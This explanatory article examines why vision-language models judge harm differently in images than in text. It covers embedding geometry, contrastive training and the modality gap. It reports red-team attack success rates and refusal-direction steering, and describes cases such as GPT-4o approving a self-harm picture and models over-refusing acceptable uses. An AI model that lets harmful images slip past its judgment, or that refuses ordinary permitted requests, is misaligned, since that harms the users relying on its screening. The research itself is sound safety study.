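# Image and Text Embedding Geometry and Consistent Values in Multimodal Models

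## What do image and text embeddings have to do with a model's values?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about documents and screen online posts for harmful material. A VLM's judgment of whether material is harmful can depend on whether the material is shown as an image or described in text. In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) describe a teenager asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether some self-harm content is suitable for social media. The model recognised the content as harmful and advised against sharing it when it was described in words, but approved it when it was shown as a picture.

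One proposed explanation is geometric. A model turns both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, and the lists for pictures occupy a different region from the lists for sentences. If a model learned what counts as harmful from sentences, what it learned may apply only in the sentences' region. "Values" here means only the pattern of a model's verdicts on what is harmful and what is acceptable.

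### Embeddings and the two main designs

An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, by which a model represents a picture, a text or a piece of either. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so distances and angles between embeddings make sense just as they do on paper. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

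The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, those at right angles score 0, and those that point in opposite directions score −1.

A picture of a dog and the word "dog" have similar embeddings only if training makes them similar. The best-known method for doing this comes from OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP is a contrastive encoder, meaning a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learn to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. Each training step compares every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, which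 makes about a billion combinations. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower it for all the rest.

A contrastive encoder on its own outputs embeddings, not text. To get a judgment from it, a user either embeds candidate labels as text and picks the one most similar to the picture, or trains a small classifier on the embeddings.

The other design joins such an encoder to a language model. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding before doing anything else. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the VLM called LLaVA by taking CLIP's image network, taking an existing chat model called Vicuna, and putting an adapter between them. The adapter, or projection layer, is the small network that converts image features into inputs a language model can read.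 In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix W, and the whole connection fits in one line:

H = W · Z

Z stands for the features that CLIP extracts from the picture, and H for a sequence of vectors, each the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes H alongside the words of the question. Liu and colleagues first trained W on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 question-and-answer samples. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, presents LLaVA as a minimal template consisting of a strong frozen image encoder, a capable language model and a shallow projector. The template does not guarantee that the projector maps image vectors close to the embeddings of words with the same meaning.

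The template also explains why safety training historically reached these models mostly through text. Developers teach chat models to decline harmful requests by fine-tuning them on written examples, and a VLM built on a chat model inherits that training. The visual training that follows may add little about harm. To train LLaVA, Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write 158,000 samples from captions and object coordinates. These were conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about everyday scenes, such as travellers trying to fit their luggage into a car. According to *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025), safety drops drastically when developers pair a safety-trained language model with a vision encoder. Some developers have since built safety training sets that contain images.

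### What counts as consistent

A model applies its values consistently if it gives the same verdict on an image and on a text that carries the same information. The *judgment gap* is the difference between the two verdicts.

The proviso is harder to satisfy than it looks. A short caption may leave out a hazard visible in a photograph of a kitchen, in which case different verdicts on the photograph and the caption are both correct. A caption can also name something as harassment when the picture leaves the viewer to infer it. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, replaced each image with a caption that a VLM wrote after seeing both the picture and the request, so that the caption would cover what mattered. Qu and colleagues used a simpler method, putting the name of the harmful concept into the question, but this makes the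 text version easier because the model doesn't have to work out what the picture is about.

Qu and colleagues also attached a blank image to their text questions, which was a sensible precaution. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models in 22 settings and found that adding a blank image clearly changed how readily the model declined requests in 17 of the settings. The model became stricter in ten of these and looser in seven. Comparing a picture with plain text therefore mixes the effect of showing the content as a picture with the effect of having any image at all.

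Even with matched inputs, a model could misjudge a picture because it failed to see the hazard, which would be a perception error and not evidence about its values. Researchers can check this by separately asking the model what the picture contains. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) reports such a check on three models and 60 pairs of images, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both images right. The models answered the perception question correctly for 48 to 51 pairs but gave correct safety verdicts for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it had still perceived the hazard. Most of these failures therefore occurred after the model perceived the hazard and before it gave a verdict, so a geometric explanation would have to apply to that stage.

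A model can also be consistent without being right. One that approves everything, for example, has no judgment gap. *SafeCap* (2026) handles this in its scoring. A judge model compares an answer from a VLM given the image with an answer from a text-only model given a caption. The two answers count as agreeing if both recognise a risk, or if neither does and neither contains harmful advice.

### One phrase, two meanings

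Researchers use "modality gap" for two different quantities. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Mind the Gap* for the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding (the two centroids). They embedded 5,000 images and their captions with CLIP and found a distance of 0.82. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so two embeddings can be at most 2 apart, and 0.82 is a large share of that maximum. The gap exists before training, and training preserves it.

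Qu and colleagues use the same phrase for the difference in behaviour in the GPT-4o example. From here on, *modality gap* means only the geometric separation between image and text representations inside a model, and *judgment gap* means the difference in verdicts. Using one name for both would suggest that the modality gap causes the judgment gap, which is still an open empirical question.

### Reading a verdict inside the model

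A language model processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation. The last token's hidden state matters most here because the model begins its answer from it.

To test whether hidden states encode the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, researchers train a linear probe. They collect hidden states from labeled inputs and use them to fit a list of weights and a threshold. The probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by its weight, adds up the products, and classifies the input as harmful if the total exceeds the threshold. High accuracy on new inputs means a flat boundary separates the two classes, but it does not prove that the model uses that boundary when it answers.

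The refusal direction is more closely tied to what the model does. It is the direction in hidden-state space along which requests a model declines differ from those it answers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed it for 13 open chat models by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Steering, which means changing hidden states while the model runs, then altered how often the models declined requests. Adding enough of the direction made them decline even harmless requests, a failure known as over-refusal.

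Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) qualify the idea of a single refusal direction in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including ones involving safety, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between declining harmful requests and declining harmless ones. Treating refusal as one axis therefore remains a fair approximation for whether a model declines, though not for how it words the answer.

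### The geometric hypothesis in two dimensions

The hypothesis is that image and text representations lie in different regions of a model's internal space, and that a rule the model learned on text for recognising harm misclassifies content in the image region. Zou and colleagues propose a version in which the modality-induced shift (the change in hidden state when content arrives as an image instead of as text) moves harmful content toward the side that the model treats as safe.

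A two-dimensional example shows what the hypothesis requires. The first coordinate represents modality and the second represents harm. There are four inputs, all of length 1, with one harmful and one benign input in each modality. We classify them with two rules. Rule A has weights (0, 1) and threshold 0, and Rule B has weights (−1, 1) and threshold 0.6.

| Input | Embedding | Score under A | Verdict of A | Score under B | Verdict of B |
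|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | harmful | 1.4 | harmful |
| Benign text | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 | benign | −0.2 | benign |
| Harmful image | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | harmful | 0.2 | **benign** |
| Benign image | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 | benign | −1.4 | benign |

The text centroid is (−0.6, 0) and the image centroid is (0.6, 0), so the modality gap is 1.2 for both rules. Rule A is right on all four inputs, while Rule B is right on both texts but misses the harmful image.

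Training on text alone cannot distinguish the rules. Every text has −0.6 as its first coordinate, so the weight of −1 adds 0.6 to every score, and the threshold of 0.6 cancels it exactly. On images, the weight and the threshold each subtract 0.6, so every image scores 1.2 further toward "benign" than the matching text. This shift causes the harmful image to be classified as benign, because its margin was only 0.8.

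More generally, if a rule puts weight w on modality and its threshold fits the texts, it shifts the scores of images by w times the gap. Whether judgments fail therefore depends on the rule's component along the gap, not just on the gap's size. Rule A would make no errors even if the regions were ten times as far apart. Rule B would still work with a gap of 0.4, because 0.8 − 0.4 is positive. With a weight of +1, a rule would instead misclassify the benign image as harmful. A repair could change the distance between the regions, change the rule's modality component, or add harmful images to the training set, which would expose Rule B's mistake.

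*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under three assumptions, training a simple classifier would not pick Rule B. The assumptions are that the gap is the same vector for every pair, that it lies at right angles to the directions in which content varies, and that content averages to zero in those directions. A linear rule trained with a squared error and a penalty on large weights then ignores the gap, because putting weight on modality increases the penalty without reducing the error. CLIP's embeddings roughly meet the assumptions. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on image embeddings to detect 80 kinds of object and then gave it captions, its predictions for image and caption agreed 96.4% of the time.

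That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Most objects are absent from most pictures, so even an untrained classifier gave the same answer for images and captions 86.4% of the time. The trained classifier's macro F1 score (an accuracy measure averaged over the 80 objects) fell from 67.9% on images to 54.3% on captions. Subtracting each modality's average embedding, which closes the gap, raised the caption score to 61.7%. The gap was mostly harmless here, but it did lower accuracy somewhat. The proof also does not extend to a VLM's language model, because that model does not learn about harm as a penalised linear classifier does, and its hidden states need not keep modality at right angles to harm.

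For VLMs, then, the component along the gap has to be measured, and *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a rough estimate. It compares the refusal direction, computed from text-only prompts, with the change in hidden state when a benign image is added to the same prompt, and finds a mean cosine similarity of 0.35. The refusal direction came from only a few hundred prompts, and adding an image to a request is not the same as showing what the request would otherwise describe. Still, two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Rule B's overlap with the gap is 0.71 in size, so 0.35 is about halfway between the harmless rule and the faulty one. In the two-dimensional example, a rule with that much overlap would displace images by 0.45 and still classify all four inputs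 correctly, because each lies 0.8 from the boundary. Real inputs lie at every distance from the boundary, so the closest ones would change sides.

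## Do models judge the same harm differently in pictures and in words?

To find out how often models approve of harmful pictures, as GPT-4o did with a self-harm picture, Qu and colleagues separately tested whether eight VLMs recognise harmful concepts in pictures and whether they judge those pictures unsafe. Most of the models recognised the concepts well but often failed to judge the pictures unsafe, even though they reliably condemned the same concepts when the question named them in words.

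### Recognising a harm and condemning it

The test set covers 75 concepts in nine categories, including hate, self-harm, deception and substance abuse. For each concept, the researchers used CLIP to search an existing collection of unsafe images for the 50 pictures most similar to the concept's phrase. Three experts checked the resulting 3,750 pictures and kept the 1,567 that clearly showed the intended concept, leaving between 1 and 50 per concept.

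In the recognition test, a model chose which of four concepts a picture showed. The wrong options came from other categories, so a model might have to tell a swastika from an assault, but never one kind of harassment from another. Five of the eight models chose correctly 90% to 97% of the time. Qwen2-VL and two sizes of InstructBLIP did so only 45% to 61% of the time, apparently because the wrong options distracted them. These scores exclude the third of all answers in which the model declined or named no option. Using CLIP to find the pictures may also have helped models such as LLaVA, which contain CLIP's image network.

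The judgment test used five general questions, such as whether an image is safe to view on social media. The text version paired the name of the concept with a blank picture. Every concept was harmful, so the right answer was always "unsafe". The models answered "unsafe" for 81% to 95% of the phrases but for 14% to 70% of the pictures, where GPT-4V did best. LLaVA-7B recognised 93% of the concepts but judged only 37% of the pictures unsafe.

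However, choosing a harm from a list is easier than noticing it unprompted. When asked whether a picture of a person at a laptop with the words "You Loser" was safe, LLaVA-7B described the person and the laptop but overlooked the insult. A model could make this mistake and still pick "cyberbullying" from four options, because the list includes the answer. The 93% therefore shows that LLaVA-7B can identify the harm when prompted, but not that it noticed the harm when judging whether the picture was safe.

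Some of the labels are also debatable. The concepts labeled unsafe that models most often judged safe include conspiracy theories such as the flat Earth, and not everyone would call a picture of a flat Earth unsafe for social media. Models also often judged workplace harassment safe, though its unsafe label is easier to defend.

### What happens when the question names a use

Whether a picture is acceptable often depends on what someone wants to do with it. A Confederate flag may be fine in a history documentary and not in a post promoting an event. Qu and colleagues therefore wrote two further questions for each concept with the help of a language model, one naming a risky use and one naming an acceptable use, and put them to three of the VLMs. They report the share of correct answers. Since "acceptable" is the correct answer for an acceptable use, subtracting that score from 100% gives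 the share of cases that a model condemned, which makes the three kinds of question easier to compare:

| Model | Input | Condemned, no use named | Condemned, risky use | Condemned, acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Picture | 37.3% | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | Words | 94.5% | 100% | 93.5% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | Picture | 42.4% | 90.8% | 60.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | Words | 93.0% | 100% | 60.9% |
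| InstructBLIP-7B | Picture | 52.1% | 88.3% | 66.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Words | 85.2% | 98.1% | 67.3% |

LLaVA-7B's judgment gap falls from 57.2 percentage points to 5.0 when the question describes a risky use. That description already puts the harm in words, so a model could answer correctly without using the picture. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that LLaVA-7B applies its values to pictures once it has the context.

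The last column supports this less flattering reading. LLaVA-7B condemned almost twice as many pictures when the question named an acceptable use as when it named no use, and the other two models also became stricter, even though naming an acceptable use should make a model more lenient. The researchers' example of an acceptable use, a documentary "examining extremist movements and their symbols", puts alarming words into the prompt, and the models may have responded to those words more than to the use.

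The table also gives reason to doubt the high scores for text. When concepts were named in words, LLaVA-7B condemned 93.5% of them even when the use was acceptable, which is over-refusal. It condemned risky uses more often than acceptable ones by 21 points for pictures, but by less than 7 points for words. So part of its judgment gap comes from condemning too readily in words, and making it judge pictures the same way would extend the over-refusal to pictures.

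Several features of the design affect the size of the gap. The blank picture in the text version can itself make a model stricter or more lenient. The researchers also counted refusals as "unsafe" verdicts. GPT-4V often declines to discuss harmful pictures, so its 70% includes refusals as well as real judgments, and its gap may look too small. Naming the concept makes the text version easier, which widens the gap. Each concept counts equally in the text score, but in the image score a concept with 50 pictures counts 50 times as much as a concept with one. A gap of 57 points is too large to be explained by refusals or weighting. It is much less certain how much of the gap would remain if the text described the whole scene.

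### The same dilemma as text, caption and picture

A fairer comparison needs a text and a picture that carry the same information. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, generated both from a single specification. Their software, Moral Dilemma Simulation, takes one of 23 dilemmas, fills in details such as who is at risk, and produces a short description and a picture of the scene in the style of a sandbox video game. It can change one detail and hold the rest fixed, so the researchers could test how each detail affects a model's decision. They made 84,240 samples and asked six VLMs to answer yes or no to whether they would act.

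In the text condition, the model gets a written description. In the image condition, it gets a picture of the scene with the same description printed in it. A difference between the two could come from vision or from the extra detail in the scene. The researchers therefore added a caption condition, in which the model first describes the picture and copies out the printed text, then answers from what it has written, without the picture. The caption condition adds detail to the text condition without adding vision, and the image condition presents that detail visually.

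The instructions in the caption condition tell the model to describe the consequences and the moral conflict, so the stakes are spelled out before it answers. This could make captions look better than pictures for reasons unrelated to vision. But the plain text condition doesn't include this extra description, and its results on the number of lives at stake were similar to those from captions.

That experiment used 2,105 samples and varied only the numbers, from one life saved and ten lost to ten saved and one lost. When LLaMA-3.2-90B read text, it chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. When it saw pictures, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the ratio. Most other models also responded less to the ratio when they saw pictures.

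LLaVA-v1.6-34B answered yes, meaning it would act, about 10% of the time on text and nearly always on pictures, apparently the largest shift of any model. Its answers barely depended on the number of lives in any condition, and a general tendency to say yes to questions about pictures would produce the same shift.

A second experiment tested whether models respond to how the harm comes about. In some versions of a dilemma, harming one person is the means of saving others, and in other versions the harm is a side effect. Many people find it worse when the harm is the means. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of making the harm a means in log odds. If a model acts with probability p, its odds of acting are p/(1 − p), and an effect of b in log odds multiplies those odds by e^b. A negative b means that the model is less likely to act when the harm is the means.

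For LLaMA-3.2-90B, the effect of making the harm a means was −0.42 in text, −0.24 with captions and +0.06 with pictures. This means it cut the odds of acting by about a third in text (e^−0.42 ≈ 0.66) and about a fifth with captions, but raised them by 6% with pictures. Of the total change of 0.48, 0.18 appeared when the model had more detail but still only words, and 0.30 appeared when it saw the picture. Without the caption condition, the whole change would have looked like an effect of vision.

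The effect of personal gain changed in a similar way. When the decision-maker stood to benefit, LLaVA-v1.6-34B became less willing to act in text (−0.17), only slightly less willing with captions (−0.05), and much more willing with pictures (+0.46).

Two models were more consistent. Gemini-2.5-flash was about as sensitive to the number of lives in pictures as in text, and Qwen3-VL-32B's judgments changed less between the two than those of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Yang and colleagues conclude that combining vision with language doesn't inevitably cause the problem, which seems right, since one counterexample is enough to show this. They also suggest that larger models are more consistent, but their evidence is mainly the comparison between the two sizes of Qwen.

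The researchers also present Gemini's refusals as evidence that pictures get around safety training. In the largest set of samples, Gemini refused 1.06% of dilemmas in text and 0.51% in pictures. The picture rate is about half the text rate, but both are very low, and the researchers had already turned down Gemini's adjustable safety filters.

In another of their results, models given text preferred to save humans over animals and the young over the old, but also women over men and the poor over the rich. With pictures, nearly all of these preferences shrank toward zero. This inconsistency is not clearly bad, because although losing the preference for humans over animals is worrying, treating rich and poor people alike is arguably an improvement.

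Misreading the printed text does not explain the main findings. In the samples about lives saved, every model copied out the text with at least 95% similarity to the original. The results are less certain for a separate set of trolley problems, which the researchers used to study how characters' attributes combine. There, GPT-4o-mini's copies had only 67% similarity and LLaMA's 84%, partly because models sometimes refused to copy the text.

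Yang and colleagues propose that pictures trigger something like fast intuition, while text allows slower deliberation. They borrow this idea from psychology but do not test it. They recorded only the models' yes-or-no answers, not how the models reached them. The analogy also fits only half of the results. In the psychological theory they cite, fast emotional reactions make people less willing to harm someone as a means, and slow reasoning makes them weigh up lives. Models that saw pictures did weigh lives less, as the analogy predicts, but they became more willing to harm someone as a means.

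The study doesn't test the geometric explanation either, because it doesn't measure distances between image and text embeddings. The researchers plotted hidden states from the two Qwen models and could roughly make out clusters for different moral concerns, which overlapped most in the caption condition. If pictures blurred moral distinctions inside the model, we would expect the most overlap in the image condition. But the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances when it reduces thousands of dimensions to three, so the plots are weak evidence either way.

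### Verdicts lean on the words

In both studies, text seems to have influenced the models more than pictures did. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined this more directly by pairing 8,444 generated pictures with 21,977 written actions, usually several per picture. Three people rated how acceptable each action was in its setting, from 1 to 5, and noted whether they had relied on the text, the picture or both. The picture mattered for 82% of the actions. For example, accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger sounds risky, but people rated it as neutral when the picture showed someone visibly overheated, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight.

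The researchers then took pairs of actions that shared a picture and had average ratings at least one point apart, and checked whether six VLMs put them in the same order as people did. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human order 53% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One rater's ordering matched that of the other two 71.8% of the time. This is a more realistic standard than a perfect score, and the models were about 10 to 19 percentage points below it.

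They also asked the VLMs to explain their ratings, and used another model to classify the evidence each explanation relied on. In cases where people had relied at least partly on the picture, 54% to 79% of explanations, depending on the VLM, relied on the text alone or on no identifiable evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest percentage, although it almost never invented visual details. A model can describe a picture accurately and still reach a verdict that would follow from the text alone.

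The classifying model agreed with human labels only 71.5% of the time, so these percentages are rough, but a behavioural check was consistent with them. Park and colleagues removed the evidence an explanation seemed to depend on and asked for a new rating. Replacing the picture with a grey patch changed ratings less often than replacing the text did.

This result suggests one way the judgment gap could arise. If a verdict depends mostly on the text, a harm that appears only in the picture will have too little influence on it, even when the model has detected the harm. The result doesn't measure the gap directly, because the picture and the text in each pair carry different information.

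Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, which tested what makes models reverse a verdict. They recorded the verdicts of 23 open models on Moralise, a benchmark of image-text pairs with expert moral labels on 13 topics, then altered the conversation or the picture without changing the moral facts. On average, 40.3% of verdicts flipped. Changes to the text flipped 41% to 64%, depending on the kind of change and the moral domain, while changes to the picture flipped 12% to 27%.

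Most of these comparisons are uneven, because several rounds of disagreement from a user push a model harder than a small tick or cross drawn on a picture. In one comparison that is close to fair, models received a misleading justification either as typed text or as words inside the picture. The typed version flipped about 42% of verdicts, and the version in the picture flipped about 25%.

Some of that difference reflects older models' limited ability to interpret pictures. Words inside the picture flipped only 3% to 5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's verdicts, and Liu and colleagues attribute the apparent stability of such models to this limitation. The flips also went in both directions, from acceptable to unacceptable and the reverse, so they show that words influence verdicts more than pictures do, not that pictures make models more permissive.

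### Requests for help show a different pattern

Judging that something is harmful and declining to help with it are different behaviours. When researchers measure the second, pictures do not consistently make models less safe. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had 26 experienced testers write 363 harmful requests, each in a text-only version and a version with a picture. They sent all of them to four commercial models and later to each model's successor, and collected 82,256 human ratings of how harmful the responses were. The attack success rates were:

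| Model | With a picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Van Doren and Ford (2025) had published the results for the four older models in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. They found that harmful requests worked slightly better overall as text alone than with pictures, although they had expected the opposite. Qwen VL Plus was the clear exception.

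These results don't contradict the findings on verdicts, because most of the requests did not show a harm in a picture. In 211 of the 363 picture versions, the harmful part was still in the typed text and the picture was harmless. Only 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text, which is closest to what Qu and colleagues studied. The rest had harmful text inside the picture. The published rates combine all three kinds, so a weakness specific to harmful pictures could easily go unnoticed in the average.

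In the newer generation, the two rates are within two points of each other for every model except Pixtral Large. For GPT and Claude, the gap narrowed because their results with pictures got worse. GPT-5's rate on text was slightly lower than GPT-4o's, but its rate with pictures was three times as high. Claude's rates rose for both, and more with pictures. Ford and colleagues note that the newer GPT and Claude models flatly refused far fewer requests. A different and smaller group of people rated the newer models, so part of the rise between generations could reflect stricter raters. This doesn't affect the comparison between pictures and text for a single model.

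### What developers report about newer models

Developers' own tests provide more recent evidence, but they aren't designed to measure a judgment gap. Google published separate safety results for text and image prompts when it compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to the news article *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, the newer model did 4.1% worse on text prompts and 9.6% worse on image prompts. Its safety results declined more on images even though, in moral dilemmas, its response to the number of lives at stake held steady between text and pictures. The two percentages describe changes from the older model, so they don't show which kind of prompt the newer one handled better overall.

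OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how often this more recent model responded safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An improvement on this test could come from better handling of pictures or from greater caution about harmful requests, which OpenAI also reports for text. Separating the two would require giving models the same requests in words alone, which the test doesn't do. The test also scores responses to requests, whereas the largest judgment gaps appeared when researchers asked models for a verdict, so we don't know whether Astra would approve a picture of something it condemns in words. The newest models with evidence about verdicts are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, which still tended to judge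 by the text where people relied on the picture.

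## Why do contrastive encoders keep images and text apart, and what does it cost?

The geometric explanation of the judgment gap starts with contrastive encoders, where researchers first found that images and text occupy separate regions of the embedding space. This was surprising because contrastive training is meant to place an image close to its caption.

### How the loss can be low while the clusters stay apart

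In each training step, the encoder embeds N images and their N captions. Let xᵢ be the embedding of image i and yᵢ the embedding of its caption. Every embedding has length 1, so xᵢ · yᵢ is their cosine similarity. The contrastive loss for image i is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all N captions. The fraction acts as the probability of picking the true caption out of the batch, and ℓᵢ approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The full loss is the mean of two averages, one of ℓᵢ over the images and one of the corresponding loss for each caption against all the images.

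The temperature τ sets how much a difference in similarity counts. CLIP learns τ during training, and it ends at 0.01. At that temperature, if the true caption's similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than a rival's, the true caption is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable.

The contrastive loss depends on how much more similar an image is to its own caption than to the other captions, not on how close the image and its caption are. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the other 32,767 captions in a batch. The loss is then about 0.00007, so moving the image and its caption closer could lower it by at most that much, even though they are still 73 degrees apart. If every image-text similarity falls by the same amount, the loss doesn't change, because the top and bottom of the fraction in the loss shrink by the same factor.

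At a temperature of 1, the same similarities give a loss of 10.2. Raising the true similarity to 1 and lowering the rest to 0 would reduce the loss to 9.4, so training would tend to keep pulling the pair together.

The standard measure of the modality gap, which is 0.82 for CLIP, is the length of the vector between the two averages:

Δ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, point out two weaknesses of this measure. It ignores whether matching pairs are close and how widely each modality's embeddings spread. A distance of 0.82 separates two tight clusters more clearly than two broad ones. Some studies therefore also train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means the two overlap, and 100% means they are completely separate.

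### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the cone effect. Random directions in a space of 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so unrelated embeddings could have an average cosine similarity near 0. In three trained networks, they found averages of 0.47 to 0.56, so each network's embeddings lie in a narrow cone. An image network with random weights had an average of 0.99, and cones appeared even when the input was random noise. They also proved that a typical layer with random weights tends to bring vectors closer in direction, so adding layers narrows the cone. Each random set of starting weights produces a different cone, so CLIP's image and text embeddings are already apart when training begins.

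To find out why training doesn't bring CLIP's image and text embeddings together, the researchers shifted them towards each other and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's temperature, the loss was lowest at the original distance. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss.

Another of their experiments suggests that the random start isn't essential, although their account makes it sound that way. They trained one encoder from an ordinary start and a second after rotating the text embeddings onto the image embeddings. In the second, the distance between the two sets of embeddings grew from 0.04 to 0.75, so training created most of that gap.

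In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed every suspected cause of the gap they could. They replaced the text network with a second image network, aligned the two at the start, and trained them on pairs of identical photographs until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier could then tell the two networks' embeddings apart with 100% accuracy. They conclude that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap. However, the networks' average embeddings were only 0.06 apart, so the experiment explains why the clusters separate but not why they are so far apart in CLIP.

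The gap was larger when the pairs were harder to match. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two image networks with the same starting weights on pairs of handwritten digits. Each pair was two versions of one original, rotated, cropped and blurred with noise in different ways. The gap grew to 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01, but only to 0.07 at 0.09.

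Their explanation is that pulling the clusters apart lowers the loss from mistakes. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.50 with its true partner and 0.52 with a wrong one. With only those two candidates and a temperature of 0.01, the loss is 2.1. If training narrows the difference to 0.01, the wrong candidate still has the higher similarity, but the loss falls to 1.3. The similarities can all be nearly equal if the candidates are in a tight cluster some way from the image. This would also explain the tiny distance that Fahim and colleagues found, because their networks matched identical photographs perfectly and so had no mistakes to reduce the loss from.

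Ordinary captions make such mistakes unavoidable. A photograph of a dog in a park shows the dog's breed, the weather and the trees, while the caption may mention only the dog. The image encoder can't predict which details the caption will include. Schrodi and colleagues call this information imbalance and argue that it is the main cause of the gap. Since training can't bring matching pairs fully together, it lowers the loss by pushing images away from captions that don't match them, which drives the modalities apart.

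They tested this on images of digits that varied in five attributes, including colour, size and thickness. The captions named the digit and one to five of the attributes. The gap shrank as the captions named more attributes, and with complete captions, training closed a gap that had been large at the start. The researchers also trained CLIP models on real photographs, cutting half or three quarters of each caption, and found that fuller captions gave smaller gaps.

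Better data may do less to narrow the gap in large models. Schrodi and colleagues compared existing encoders trained with and without filtering out poorly matched pairs. Among the smallest encoders, the distance was 0.73 without filtering and between 0.35 and 0.52 with it. Among the largest, it was 0.88 without filtering and about 0.85 with it.

The training experiments that report distances line up as follows:

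| Study | Training pairs and start | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Photographs and captions, ordinary start | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Liang and colleagues | Photographs and captions, aligned start | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Fahim and colleagues | Identical photographs, aligned start | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Mager and colleagues | Altered digits, identical start, temperature 0.01 | about 0 | 0.75 |
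| Mager and colleagues | Altered digits, identical start, temperature 0.09 | about 0 | 0.07 |

Separate cones at the start make the final gap larger, but a gap can form without them. A low temperature combined with uncertainty about which items match seems to be enough. The digit experiment also suggests that neither modality has to be richer than the other, since both sides were images altered in the same ways. On this reading, information imbalance is the usual source of the uncertainty in real data, and the two accounts are compatible.

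### What the theorems settle

Two sets of proofs lead to different conclusions about the gap's underlying cause. In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) show that with unlimited pairs and no restrictions, the loss is lowest when every image coincides with its caption and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere. The gap at the lowest loss is still zero if each modality has to stay inside a cone. But if images and text lie in two different flat slices of the space, the gap can't shrink below the smallest angle between the slices. CLIP's embeddings do leave some dimensions unused, which is known as dimension collapse, and Yi, Douady and Chen conclude that this is the gap's true origin.

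Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, ask instead where training ends up, which need not be the arrangement with the lowest loss. They start with image and text embeddings in two tight clusters that are far apart, and prove that training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. If each image then matches exactly one caption and each caption exactly one image, the pull from a point's partner along that line cancels the push from all the other points. Training continues to align the pairs in every other direction but leaves the gap in place.

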